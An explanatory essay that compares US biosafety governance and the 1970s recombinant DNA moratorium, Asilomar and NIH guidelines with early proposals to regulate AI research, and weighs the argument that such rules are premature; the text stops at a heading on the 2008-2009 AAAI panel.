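# Should AI research be governed like biotechnology, or is it too early for such rules?

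## What biosafety rules are, and what it means to call AI rules premature

Biosafety rules are written precautions that keep dangerous organisms inside the laboratories where people study them. A biologist in the United States who wants to put a new gene into a virus may have to describe the experiment to a committee, wait for its approval and then do the work in a room built for the purpose. For most of its history, research on artificial intelligence (AI) had nothing equivalent. Since at least 2009 people have asked whether it should have similar rules, on the grounds that AI systems might also do harm that their makers did not intend and could not undo. A common answer is that such rules may make sense one day but it is too early for them now.

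Whether that answer is right depends partly on what the biologists' rules consist of, since "rules" can mean anything from advice to criminal law. It also depends on what "too early" means. People use the phrase for at least four objections, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

### How the United States oversees biological research

Most of the American biosafety system depends on research funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, publishes guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Here, "guidelines" means written research rules that are not statutes but bind through funding conditions, employers or professional pressure. The NIH guidelines grew out of proposals that molecular biologists made at the 1975 Asilomar conference in California.

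The current NIH guidelines (2024) require an institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research to apply them to all such research on its premises, including projects funded by others, such as private foundations. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for the offending project and for other recombinant DNA research there. NIH can also require the institution to get approval before starting future projects. The guidelines don't bind a company that takes no NIH money, though NIH encourages it to follow them.

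The amount of review rises with the hazard. Some experiments are exempt. For others, the researcher only has to notify a local committee when the work begins, and riskier ones need the committee's approval first. To clone the gene for a toxin as potent as botulinum toxin, a researcher also needs approval from NIH's own staff. The strictest review is for experiments that give a microbe drug resistance it does not acquire naturally, if that resistance could make a disease harder to control. These need the NIH director's approval, after at least 15 days of public comment.

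A local body, the institutional biosafety committee, does most of the day-to-day reviewing. It has at least five members, and two or more must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution; a local health official would qualify. Members may not review their own projects or any in which they have a direct financial interest. The committee checks the proposed precautions, the facilities and the staff's training. Significant accidents and violations must be reported to NIH within 30 days. If the guidelines do not explicitly cover an experiment, the committee may not let it start until NIH has decided what precautions it needs. This bears directly on the argument about AI because it means that research can be held up when no rule yet covers it.

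Some research is dangerous even if the organisms never leave the building. Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results could also cause harm. For example, someone could use a published recipe to make a more contagious virus. The U.S. government reviews such work separately. Since July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has governed this review. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. They count as dangerous only if the work seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or re-creating an extinct one, and could have seriously bad consequences for society.

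Work that might meet that definition goes through more steps before it is funded. The lead scientist attests in writing to what the project involves. A panel of at least five experts at the institution then weighs risks against benefits with the scientist, and an independent federal body advises the funding agency. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their panels, and those that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH is also rewriting its own rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines and cover hazardous organisms whether or not they are genetically modified, while removing paperwork for low-risk research.

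### Biosafety levels and the two kinds of containment

A biosafety level is one of four grades of laboratory precaution, matched to the danger of the organism and the work. The example organisms below come from a training lesson by the CDC, the federal public health agency. The precautions come from *Biosafety Levels*, a page by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

| Level | Example organism | One precaution |
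|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* | Standard good laboratory practice, with no special equipment |
| 2 | *Staphylococcus aureus*, which poses a moderate hazard | Doors that close by themselves and lock |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium, which spreads through the air and can kill | Air that flows from the corridor into the laboratory |
| 4 | Ebola virus, which is frequently fatal | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets |

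Each level adds precautions to those of the level below. NIH sorts organisms into four risk groups by how ill they make a healthy adult and whether a treatment exists, and the level depends on both the risk group and what the researcher plans to do. Researchers can grow dengue virus in culture at level 2, but NIH recommends more protection for anyone who injects it into animals. Blood samples containing HIV belong at level 2 and industrial volumes of the virus at level 3. Competent people can disagree about such cases, and NIH concedes that "risk assessment is ultimately a subjective process." Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, loosely patterned its AI Safety Levels on these biosafety levels.

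The table covers only physical containment, meaning the rooms, equipment and procedures that separate the organism from the outside world. In biological containment, researchers choose or weaken the organism so that it dies or cannot infect anything if it escapes. They can do the same to the vector, the virus or loop of DNA that carries a new gene into a cell. According to NIH, a well-designed vector cuts the chance of spread by many orders of magnitude. Biological containment is a backup for when physical containment fails, such as when a filter tears or a technician skips a step. Because the two complement each other, NIH lets laboratories combine them in different proportions. A rough AI counterpart to physical containment would be a computer with no internet connection, and the counterpart to biological containment would be a model that lacks the skills to do damage if it gets out.

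### What a guideline can do and what takes a statute

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It can bind people who take no public money, and courts can enforce it with fines or prison. Funding conditions cannot bind those people, and the U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote to its 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would take further statutory action. The infectious disease news service CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy affects only federally supported work for now. Congress has legislated for a narrower set of hazards. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, which the new policy leaves in force, the government regulates who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work.

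Guidelines are easier to change than laws. NIH has amended its own 28 times since the version of June 1994, without needing a vote in Congress each time. Guidelines can also apply abroad through funding, since NIH requires the research it funds in other countries to follow reasonably consistent safety practices. And they can leave more to judgment than a criminal law safely could. NIH asks institutions to respect the intent of its guidelines as well as the details. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the manual that defines the biosafety levels, is looser still. It describes itself as advisory because no single document could list every combination of risk and precaution, though it recognises that some people use it as regulation anyway.

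Under the 2026 policy, anyone who accepts a federal life-science grant must confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who obtained it through false statements. An institution that falsely certifies a project therefore risks being sued as well as losing its grant.

The source of funding is an awkward difference for AI. Private companies build most frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and fund the work largely from revenue and investment, so a condition on public research grants would cover almost none of it. Guidelines for these companies would have to be enforced through the employer, professional pressure, or something the companies want from a government, such as contracts.

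### Four meanings of "too early"

Someone who calls AI rules premature leaves open that such rules may be appropriate later, so it is fair to ask what would have to happen first.

People who call AI rules premature may mean that the danger is too remote, because no AI system that exists, or is likely to exist soon, could do the harm the rules are supposed to prevent. A system that did such harm, even in a realistic test, would refute this. A trend might also refute it, without any accident, if it suggested that dangerous systems would arrive before anyone could get rules ready. Whether a danger is remote depends on how long the rules take to prepare. A danger ten years away is remote for a professional code that a committee can draft in months, but much less remote for a treaty.

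A person can think the danger from AI is close and still object that people know too little to write good rules. Inward airflow makes sense in a level 3 laboratory because biologists know that tuberculosis travels through the air. People who don't know how an AI system would cause harm cannot say which experiments a rule should cover or which precautions would work. This objection stops being persuasive when tests reliably identify dangerous systems in advance, separate evaluators get the same results from those tests, and particular precautions measurably lower the risk.

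How much regulators need to know before writing a rule depends on the kind of rule. NIH writes provisional rules for cases where it admits it lacks knowledge. It tells researchers to assume at first that transferred DNA will do in its new host what it did in the old one. For gene drives, genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows, it suggests that researchers consider stricter containment until data support less. Regulators need to know less to write provisional rules than permanent ones, but they still need some idea of which choice is more cautious, and in a new field people may disagree about that.

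The objection that the time gained could not be used applies mainly to two kinds of delay. One is a moratorium, which is an agreed or imposed halt to a defined class of experiments while their risks are assessed. The other is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. If safety researchers can learn what they need only from the more capable systems being held back, they would know about as little after the delay as before it. To answer this, a supporter of delay would have to name studies that researchers can finish on existing systems in the time available, with results that would change what developers do next. The objection is much weaker against a review committee, which can be useful without slowing the whole field.

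Finally, the rules might do more harm than good. They take up researchers' time, delay useful products and may let competitors who ignore them get ahead. Biologists make this complaint about their own rules. After the July 2026 policy came out, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) told CIDRAP that it would rather see investment in safe facilities and training than a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease. A comparison of similar laboratories with and without the rules would be good evidence against the objection if it showed a small burden and fewer accidents. If competitors committed to the same limits, following the rules would also be less of a disadvantage. This objection is about timing only if the speaker expects the balance to shift, for instance because the harms from AI will grow or compliance will become less of a burden.

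In practice, one of the four can apply without the others. A serious accident, for example, would show that the danger was not remote, but might still leave everyone unsure what rule would have prevented it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard reply to calls for waiting comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science, in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily steer a technology early in its life, but don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes the rest of his argument: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." For example, a town with ten cars can decide in an afternoon where cars may go, but it doesn't yet know what traffic will do to its air. By the time it knows, half its residents drive to work,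 and restricting cars is much harder.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people know little about a young technology's effects because it is still changing, and its effects show only after it has been widely deployed and built into social and economic life. By then the technology is hard to control because firms have invested in it and customers depend on it. Waiting longer does not solve this problem, since people learn about the effects through the same widespread use that makes the technology hard to control.

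Collingridge's argument is strongest against the objection that people know too little. Collingridge accepts that they do, but points out that a technology may become harder to control while they wait to learn more. The argument is weaker against the claim that the danger is remote, since waiting does little harm if the danger really is far off and control will still be possible nearer the time. It does not help explain what researchers would do with a pause.

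It is not a case for acting early either. People who write rules at the start know little, so they may guard against the wrong harm, and their rule may be hard to repeal once it has defenders. Some writers doubt that the choice is so stark, and *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that it is not a true dilemma. Rules that are easy to revise at least make the choice less stark, because an early mistake then does less harm. NIH states that its guidelines "will never be complete or final", and it can lower the containment it asks for when biosafety data show that an experiment is safer than people feared.

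## How recombinant DNA research was paused, given rules and largely freed again, 1971 to 1982

The biologists who wrote the first rules for recombinant DNA had no accident to learn from and very little data. They put off some experiments in 1974 and agreed on provisional safety measures in 1975. NIH turned these measures into guidelines in 1976, and by the end of 1981 it had exempted most of the research from them. Scientists in no other field had restrained their own work like this before it hurt anyone, so people who want rules for AI often start with this example. It gives them only limited support, because the danger turned out to be very small.

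### The experiment that Paul Berg gave up

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He wanted to know whether the virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, wondered whether bacteria might copy the SV40 DNA. The obvious bacterium to use was *E. coli*, which biologists knew well and which lives in the human gut.

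That June, Mertz described the plans at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where they alarmed her instructor, Robert Pollack. On 28 June he telephoned Berg, worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect the people who worked with them. Laboratory habits at the time made this easy to imagine. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975, describes people handling viruses on open tables and sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. Many newcomers to molecular biology had hardly any training in handling germs.

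Berg was annoyed at first, but he asked other scientists what they thought. His group made the hybrid molecule in 1972 but did not put it into bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

At that time few laboratories could have done the experiment anyway. This changed in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer of the University of California told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a specialist meeting in New Hampshire, about a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms. Most attendees voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the academy's president, warning that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for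 a committee to study the problem and recommend "specific actions or guidelines should that seem necessary." They did not ask anyone to stop work, although the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* dates the call for a halt to this meeting.

### The moratorium of July 1974

The Academy gave the job to Berg. By then other scientists were asking for plasmids, the small loops of bacterial DNA that can carry a foreign gene into a cell. Some of them planned the same sort of tumour virus experiment that he had given up, and he told Time's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked." His committee met in April 1974, and *Science* published its letter on 26 July. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

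- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

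The committee was more lenient about putting other animal DNA into bacteria. It asked scientists to weigh such experiments carefully, because animal cells often contain stretches of DNA that also occur in tumour viruses. It asked for no restraint on the rest of molecular biology.

The committee's members conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay might mean losing some worthwhile research. They agreed with the premise of one of the "too early" objections, that too little was known, but drew the opposite conclusion. Because nobody could predict how the new organisms would behave, the committee wanted researchers to wait before making them.

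They asked the director of NIH to use the pause to set up an advisory committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, find ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. They also wanted an international meeting early the next year. The pause was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them.

The moratorium lasted seven months, and apparently everyone kept to it. It gave people time to organise, but they learned little about how large the danger was. The most informative tests came years later, from laboratories already working under the rules. If the biologists had insisted on measuring the risk before resuming research, the halt would have been much longer.

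### The 1975 Asilomar conference

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They had to decide whether to end the moratorium and, if so, on what terms. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. They recommended that researchers plan containment into each experiment and match it to the estimated risk. Precautions should be strictest at the start and be adjusted as scientists learned more.

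The organisers sorted experiments into four grades, from minimal to high risk. The lowest grade required laboratory coats and banned eating, drinking and smoking at work, while the highest required air locks, a change of clothes and a shower on the way out. Some experiments seemed too dangerous to do with the facilities then available, because they involved DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, or more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

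The most original idea at the conference was to rely on bacteria that could not live outside a laboratory. Part of the safety plan depended on these bacteria, but researchers were still developing them when the conference ended.

Michael Rogers, who covered the meeting as a journalist, remembers it as contentious in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* (2023). He says the scientists feared that Congress would write much harsher rules if they failed to write their own. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, told them what they might owe if their work injured someone. Katja Grace wrote the fullest assessment of the conference, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), to find out what people worried about AI could learn from it. She reports that the organisers had meant to avoid a vote because they did not expect agreement, but the participants insisted on one and backed the recommendations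 overwhelmingly.

A few eminent scientists voted against the rules. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) names James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Joshua Lederberg, who had discovered mating in bacteria. They warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify might end with police in the laboratory. Grace adds Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had developed the new technique with Boyer. Watson and Cohen had signed the July 1974 letter, so they had supported a short pause but opposed the rules that followed.

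This warning was partly right, since the rules did guard against hazards that were mostly imaginary. But scientists were mostly not policed, because Congress never passed a law on the research, although one city did introduce fines. There may also have been more dissent than the vote showed. Grace cites the historian Henry Bourne, who drew on Cohen's and Boyer's accounts to suggest that some participants were afraid to vote as they thought.

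Other critics thought the conference's scope was too narrow. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Berg and another organiser, David Baltimore, later said the meeting succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the participants had looked mainly at experiments they wanted to do themselves and had ignored commercial uses and misuse. One of the conference's working groups did warn about military applications and recommended banning them by treaty, but the final summary omits both the warning and the recommendation.

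### How the 1976 guidelines worked

NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974. The committee spent about a year and a half on the guidelines, and Fredrickson released them on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) announced that from that day the guidelines governed research in its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. A notice of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* acknowledges that they were stricter than the recommendations from the 1975 Asilomar conference.

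NIH set a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment for each kind of experiment. The physical levels, P1 to P4, resembled today's biosafety levels 1 to 4. P3, for example, required lower air pressure inside the laboratory than outside.

Biological containment for *E. coli* had three levels, all using a laboratory strain called K-12, which does not usually settle in the human bowel. EK1 allowed ordinary K-12. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required animal tests to confirm that the strain was this weak.

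*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists the combinations that NIH required. The examples below are for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher puts an unsorted mixture of an organism's DNA fragments into *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
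| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Fish, frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Adult primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

The rules for primate DNA were among the strictest because primate tissue might contain viruses that infect people, and because primate genes were more likely to function in a human body. Mixtures were riskier than single genes because nobody knew everything in them. A researcher who had purified a fragment to 99 percent and shown it to be harmless could lower either the physical containment (P) or the biological containment (EK) by one step. For bird DNA, that meant P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

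Suppose that in January 1977 a biologist wanted to do the experiment that had worried Pollack and put SV40 DNA into *E. coli*. NIH barred DNA from tumour viruses of moderate risk, but the National Cancer Institute had classed SV40 as low risk, so she could apply. For DNA from an animal virus she needed P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. No one had yet submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so she needed a P4 laboratory, and there were few of them. Her host could be χ1776, a strain NIH had certified as EK2. A committee at her university could check that the laboratory met the standard, and NIH's scientific reviewers would assess her estimate of the hazard along with her grant application. If she later isolated a piece of the viral DNA and showed that it was free of the virus's harmful regions, she could continue at P3 with the same bacteria.

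There were other experiments that NIH would not allow even in a P4 laboratory:

- using DNA from the more dangerous classes of pathogen, such as smallpox virus
- making recombinants that contained the genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin
- making a plant disease more virulent or able to attack more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes new drug resistance in the cases that now need the NIH director's approval
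- growing more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the advisory committee granted an exception

NIH prohibited some experiments because it judged that containment might fail and that the result could be too serious to risk. British scientists, who wrote their own guidelines at about the same time, saw no need to prohibit any experiment outright.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts, decides for itself

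On the day Fredrickson released the guidelines, the Cambridge city council held a hearing on them. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work, and a local newspaper had reported the plan. On 7 July 1976 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on all experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. It also asked for a citizens' board to examine the risks.

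The city manager, James Sullivan, kept molecular biologists off the board. In his letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that the scientists were divided and that he would struggle to find experts who had not already made up their minds. He also thought that people with a stake in the experiments should not control them. The board's eight members included a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nurse and an infectious disease doctor.

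Some activists thought the council had stopped the wrong experiments. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), a Boston group pointed out that NIH had ranked the experiments by judgment, without measuring any risks. If the ranking was wrong, the supposedly safer work might be the greater threat to the city, since it went on without special barriers. The group wanted a national moratorium on combining genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally, covering industry and weapons research as well as universities. The moratorium would last until the public had a say, the dangers had been reassessed, and scientists had developed methods that did not create new microbes.

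The board heard 75 hours of testimony and concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to extend the halt by another 90 days. The council settled on 30, according to Dalton's report from the meeting, *DNA, Eventually*. The moratorium was meant to last three months but lasted seven.

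On 7 February 1977 the Cambridge city council unanimously passed its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). It made the NIH guidelines law for everyone in the city, whoever funded the work, and set a fine of $200 a day for violations. It banned any experiment that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2, so the SV40 experiment described above would have been illegal there. If NIH later relaxed its requirements for an experiment, a city committee still had to approve it.

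Congress also came close to legislating. Between 1976 and 1979 its members introduced twelve bills. Some would have required researchers to get licences, and one would have stopped all the work pending a risk assessment. Two bills got through committee in 1977 and 1978, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to legislation, partly because they were easier to revise.

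### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH soon made use of that flexibility. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, an official history for Congress, gives the dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH lowers the requirements for many *E. coli* experiments and sets up a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | It lowers physical containment for some K-12 experiments and lets many researchers notify only their local committee |
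| November 1980 | It lowers physical containment for more types of host cell |
| July 1981 | It exempts research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | It adopts a simpler version, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

The exemption of July 1981 mattered most, because about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12.

Some of the reassuring evidence was already available in 1976. Singer mentions a test in which someone swallowed about 100 billion particles of lambda, a bacterial virus that researchers use to carry genes. None were found in the person's stool. K-12 passed through the gut without settling there, and the plasmids that NIH allowed were very unlikely to move from it into other bacteria.

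By 1979 NIH could also point to several years of experiments with no known harm. This was limited evidence that the organisms were harmless, because the researchers had worked under strict containment, which might have prevented any harm. To find out, somebody had to deliberately expose animals to a recombinant organism.

Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH did this with polyoma, a mouse virus, and published the results in *Science* in 1979. Rowe had served on the committee that wrote the 1976 guidelines. Polyoma was a good choice because it infects mice very easily but does not appear to infect people. If bacteria carrying the virus's DNA could pass on the virus, mice exposed to them should become infected.

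The team put the complete DNA of the virus into plasmids and into lambda, and grew these in weakened *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then checked the animals for infection. Bacteria that carried a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice. The DNA could still infect mice when the researchers cut it out of the plasmid and injected it. When they joined two copies end to end, some of the injected preparations caused infections, though far less efficiently than the virus does.

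Putting this virus's DNA into bacteria made it much less dangerous than the virus itself. Pollack had feared nearly the opposite, as had NIH when it required P4 for such work. But the team had tested only one virus in one kind of animal. Their results did not show what would happen with a gene for a toxin or for drug resistance, and NIH was right to keep treating those genes separately.

In April 1981 Baltimore and another biologist, Allan Campbell, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had helped to organise both the moratorium and the 1975 Asilomar conference. The NIH advisory committee considered several versions of the proposal, then voted 17–3 in February 1982 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions that received NIH money. That June it declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons, on the grounds that the international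 convention of 1972 already covered such weapons.

Most of the research went from strict containment to exemption in five years, and some of the people who had called for caution led the push to relax the rules. This is some evidence against a worry that opponents of early rules often have, that the rules will outlive the reasons for them. These rules were easier to relax because they were only guidelines and the biologists had described them as provisional from the beginning.

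### Whether the rules prevented anything

The lack of disasters does not by itself show that the rules worked, because there would have been none without the rules either if the hazards did not exist. Rogers writes that the rules "have worked well enough" and notes that genetic engineering has caused no disasters in 50 years. But Grace concludes that the dangers that led to the 1975 Asilomar conference were close to non-existent, so the conference cannot have averted them.

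Grace treats this as separate from whether the scientists were right to worry, which experts still dispute. A small chance of a terrible outcome can justify precautions, and many supporters of the rules never thought harm was likely. Grace found no strong argument that the research was safe that they should have seen at the time, and no strong evidence of a near miss.

Grace thinks the precautions would have helped if the organisms had been dangerous, but she cannot say how much. The weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its makers believed. The value of a partial barrier also depends on the harm an escape would cause. In her example, organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. This would prevent half of the harm if each escape caused a stomach ache, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, it would only delay the disaster by about a month.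 One could test the barriers by finding out how often harmless recombinant organisms escaped from laboratories in those years, but Grace did not attempt this.

She is also unsure whether the scientists would have stopped for longer if the danger had looked worse. They wanted to get back to work, and some believed on principle that nobody should restrict science. They tended to think that other people's experiments were risky and their own were safe. Pollack later admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own research. A seven-month pause on a limited set of experiments is weak evidence that the same people would have given up a large part of their field.

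The episode had some benefits whether or not the danger was real. Researchers who had come from chemistry learned to handle microbes properly, and Berg believed that the scientists earned public trust by raising the problem themselves. But the moratorium delayed promising work, and Baltimore thought the attention to recombinant DNA had distracted people from natural pathogens, which he considered more effective as weapons.

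### Why scientists complied

Nobody could punish a scientist for breaking the 1974 moratorium. Grace attributes scientists' compliance mostly to social pressure, which works best when people know one another. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom she cites, suspects that the small size of the field made agreement easier. It probably also helped that Berg, Boyer and Cohen had all signed the letter, because they were among the leaders in the technique and others were asking them for materials. The request was also modest, since it covered only a few kinds of experiment and came with a plan for ending the pause.

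Researchers also had money at stake in following the guidelines, since NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. Other federal agencies agreed to apply the same rules to the research they funded, so academic biologists had few ways to avoid them.

Companies that took no NIH money seem to have followed the guidelines anyway. Johnson describes this as voluntary, and Grace reports that companies were more careful than most universities because they had strong incentives and more money to spend on safety. But the National Library of Medicine says the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their regulatory powers to make private laboratories comply. If that is right, the companies' record is weaker evidence that voluntary rules are enough.

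The scientists also had reasons to fear the consequences of doing nothing. Dworkin's talk about lawsuits frightened many of those at the 1975 Asilomar conference, and legislation remained a threat throughout the period. Their interests partly coincided with the public's, because adopting rules that looked responsible was also their best protection against stricter ones.

Berg came to doubt that the approach would work again. About 25 years after the conference, in remarks that Asimov's *The Biorisk Question* quotes, he credited its success to prompt action, before an "entrenched, intransigent, and chronic opposition" could form. He thought newer technologies too often involved economic self-interest and moral disputes that a meeting of scientists could not settle. In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, so few people stood to lose money from a delay.

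## The first proposals to copy the biologists, and the first answer that it was too early, 2000 to 2014

Around the time Paul Berg came to doubt that the approach of the 1975 Asilomar conference would work again, a few people in computing began to ask whether their own field needed restraint. One of them, Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, attracted wide attention. He looked to biology for a precedent, but he chose the ban on biological weapons and never mentioned Asilomar.

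### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired, Joy (2000) grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of devices from single atoms and molecules. He argued that a robot, an engineered germ or a molecular machine might copy itself and get out of control, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, so a small group could cause a disaster. He thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

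Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by giving up the pursuit of certain knowledge. His model was the unilateral American decision to stop developing biological weapons, a commitment that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention later made international. The United States had reasoned that these weapons were hard to create but easy to copy, so its own research would end up arming its enemies. Joy thought the same was true of machines that could replicate themselves.

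Joy saw one weakness in the comparison. Biological weapons were military projects, whereas companies were developing robotics to sell, so inspectors would have to work inside private firms and on computer networks, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations. But even the ban on biological weapons had proved hard to verify, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining the 1972 convention. Joy also never listed the experiments he wanted stopped, so an AI researcher who agreed with him in 2000 would not have known what work to give up.

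The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real and did not call the worry premature, but he objected to abandoning whole fields because that would deny treatments to sick people and leave the technology to terrorists and others who ignored the ban. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, meaning narrow bans on particular designs. One of his examples was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should not build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment.

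The Foresight Institute copied the biologists when it wrote guidelines for molecular machines in 2000. It cited the NIH guidelines as evidence that people can usefully prepare for a technology, while conceding that molecular machines would differ from living things as much as a 747 differs from a sparrow. Lewis (2009) complained that the 2000 guidelines dwelt on runaway replicators, which people in the field had already recognised as a distraction, and that the 2006 version still prohibited such replicators. NIH had been able to relax its rules because biologists were doing the experiments and could see which precautions were unnecessary, but nobody could do experiments on molecular machines that did not exist.

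### Review boards for research on general AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made a proposal much closer to biosafety review. In a 2011 conference paper, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, he challenged his colleagues to build systems that could prove they were safe even under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their more capable successors. He then expanded the paper with Joshua Fox of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

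In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2013) called for AI research review boards "comparable to those employed in the review of medical research proposals." AI experts with some training in ethics would sort proposals into two classes. Research on narrow AI, built for a single job such as sorting mail or checking spelling, could go ahead. Research that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities or better, would face limits "ranging from supervision, to funding limits, to a partial or complete ban." The boards would encourage research on making AGI safe, unless that research was itself too risky.

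They thought AGI might arrive within decades. Because almost any goal takes resources, they thought a system that could improve itself might compete with people for the resources they need to live, even if it wasn't hostile, and that people would lose. They therefore considered AGI research unethical "without careful safety design in advance". They also had a reason that biologists never needed: an AI modelled on the human mind might feel pain, which would make some experiments on it wrong.

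They cited both medical review and the 1975 Asilomar conference as precedents. Medical boards had managed to control research with little formal power, they wrote, and biologists had mostly kept to their rules even though breaking them might have given someone a competitive edge. The biologists had acted before anyone was hurt, but Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, traces medical review to abuses that had already happened, such as Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers observed men with syphilis for 40 years without protecting them. Someone who wanted to wait for evidence of harm before regulating AI could therefore cite medical review too.

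Jordan's main complaint was that people who called for AI review boards had not designed one. They had not settled whether one board should cover every kind of AI, whether it should be local or international, or whether it could stop a project. Yampolskiy and Fox did say who should sit on their boards and that some research might be banned, but not who would appoint the members or what would make a company submit its plans. Jordan's main model was the institutional biosafety committee. The United States had 1,362 of these committees registered in September 2019, so a local system on that scale was at least possible.

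### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

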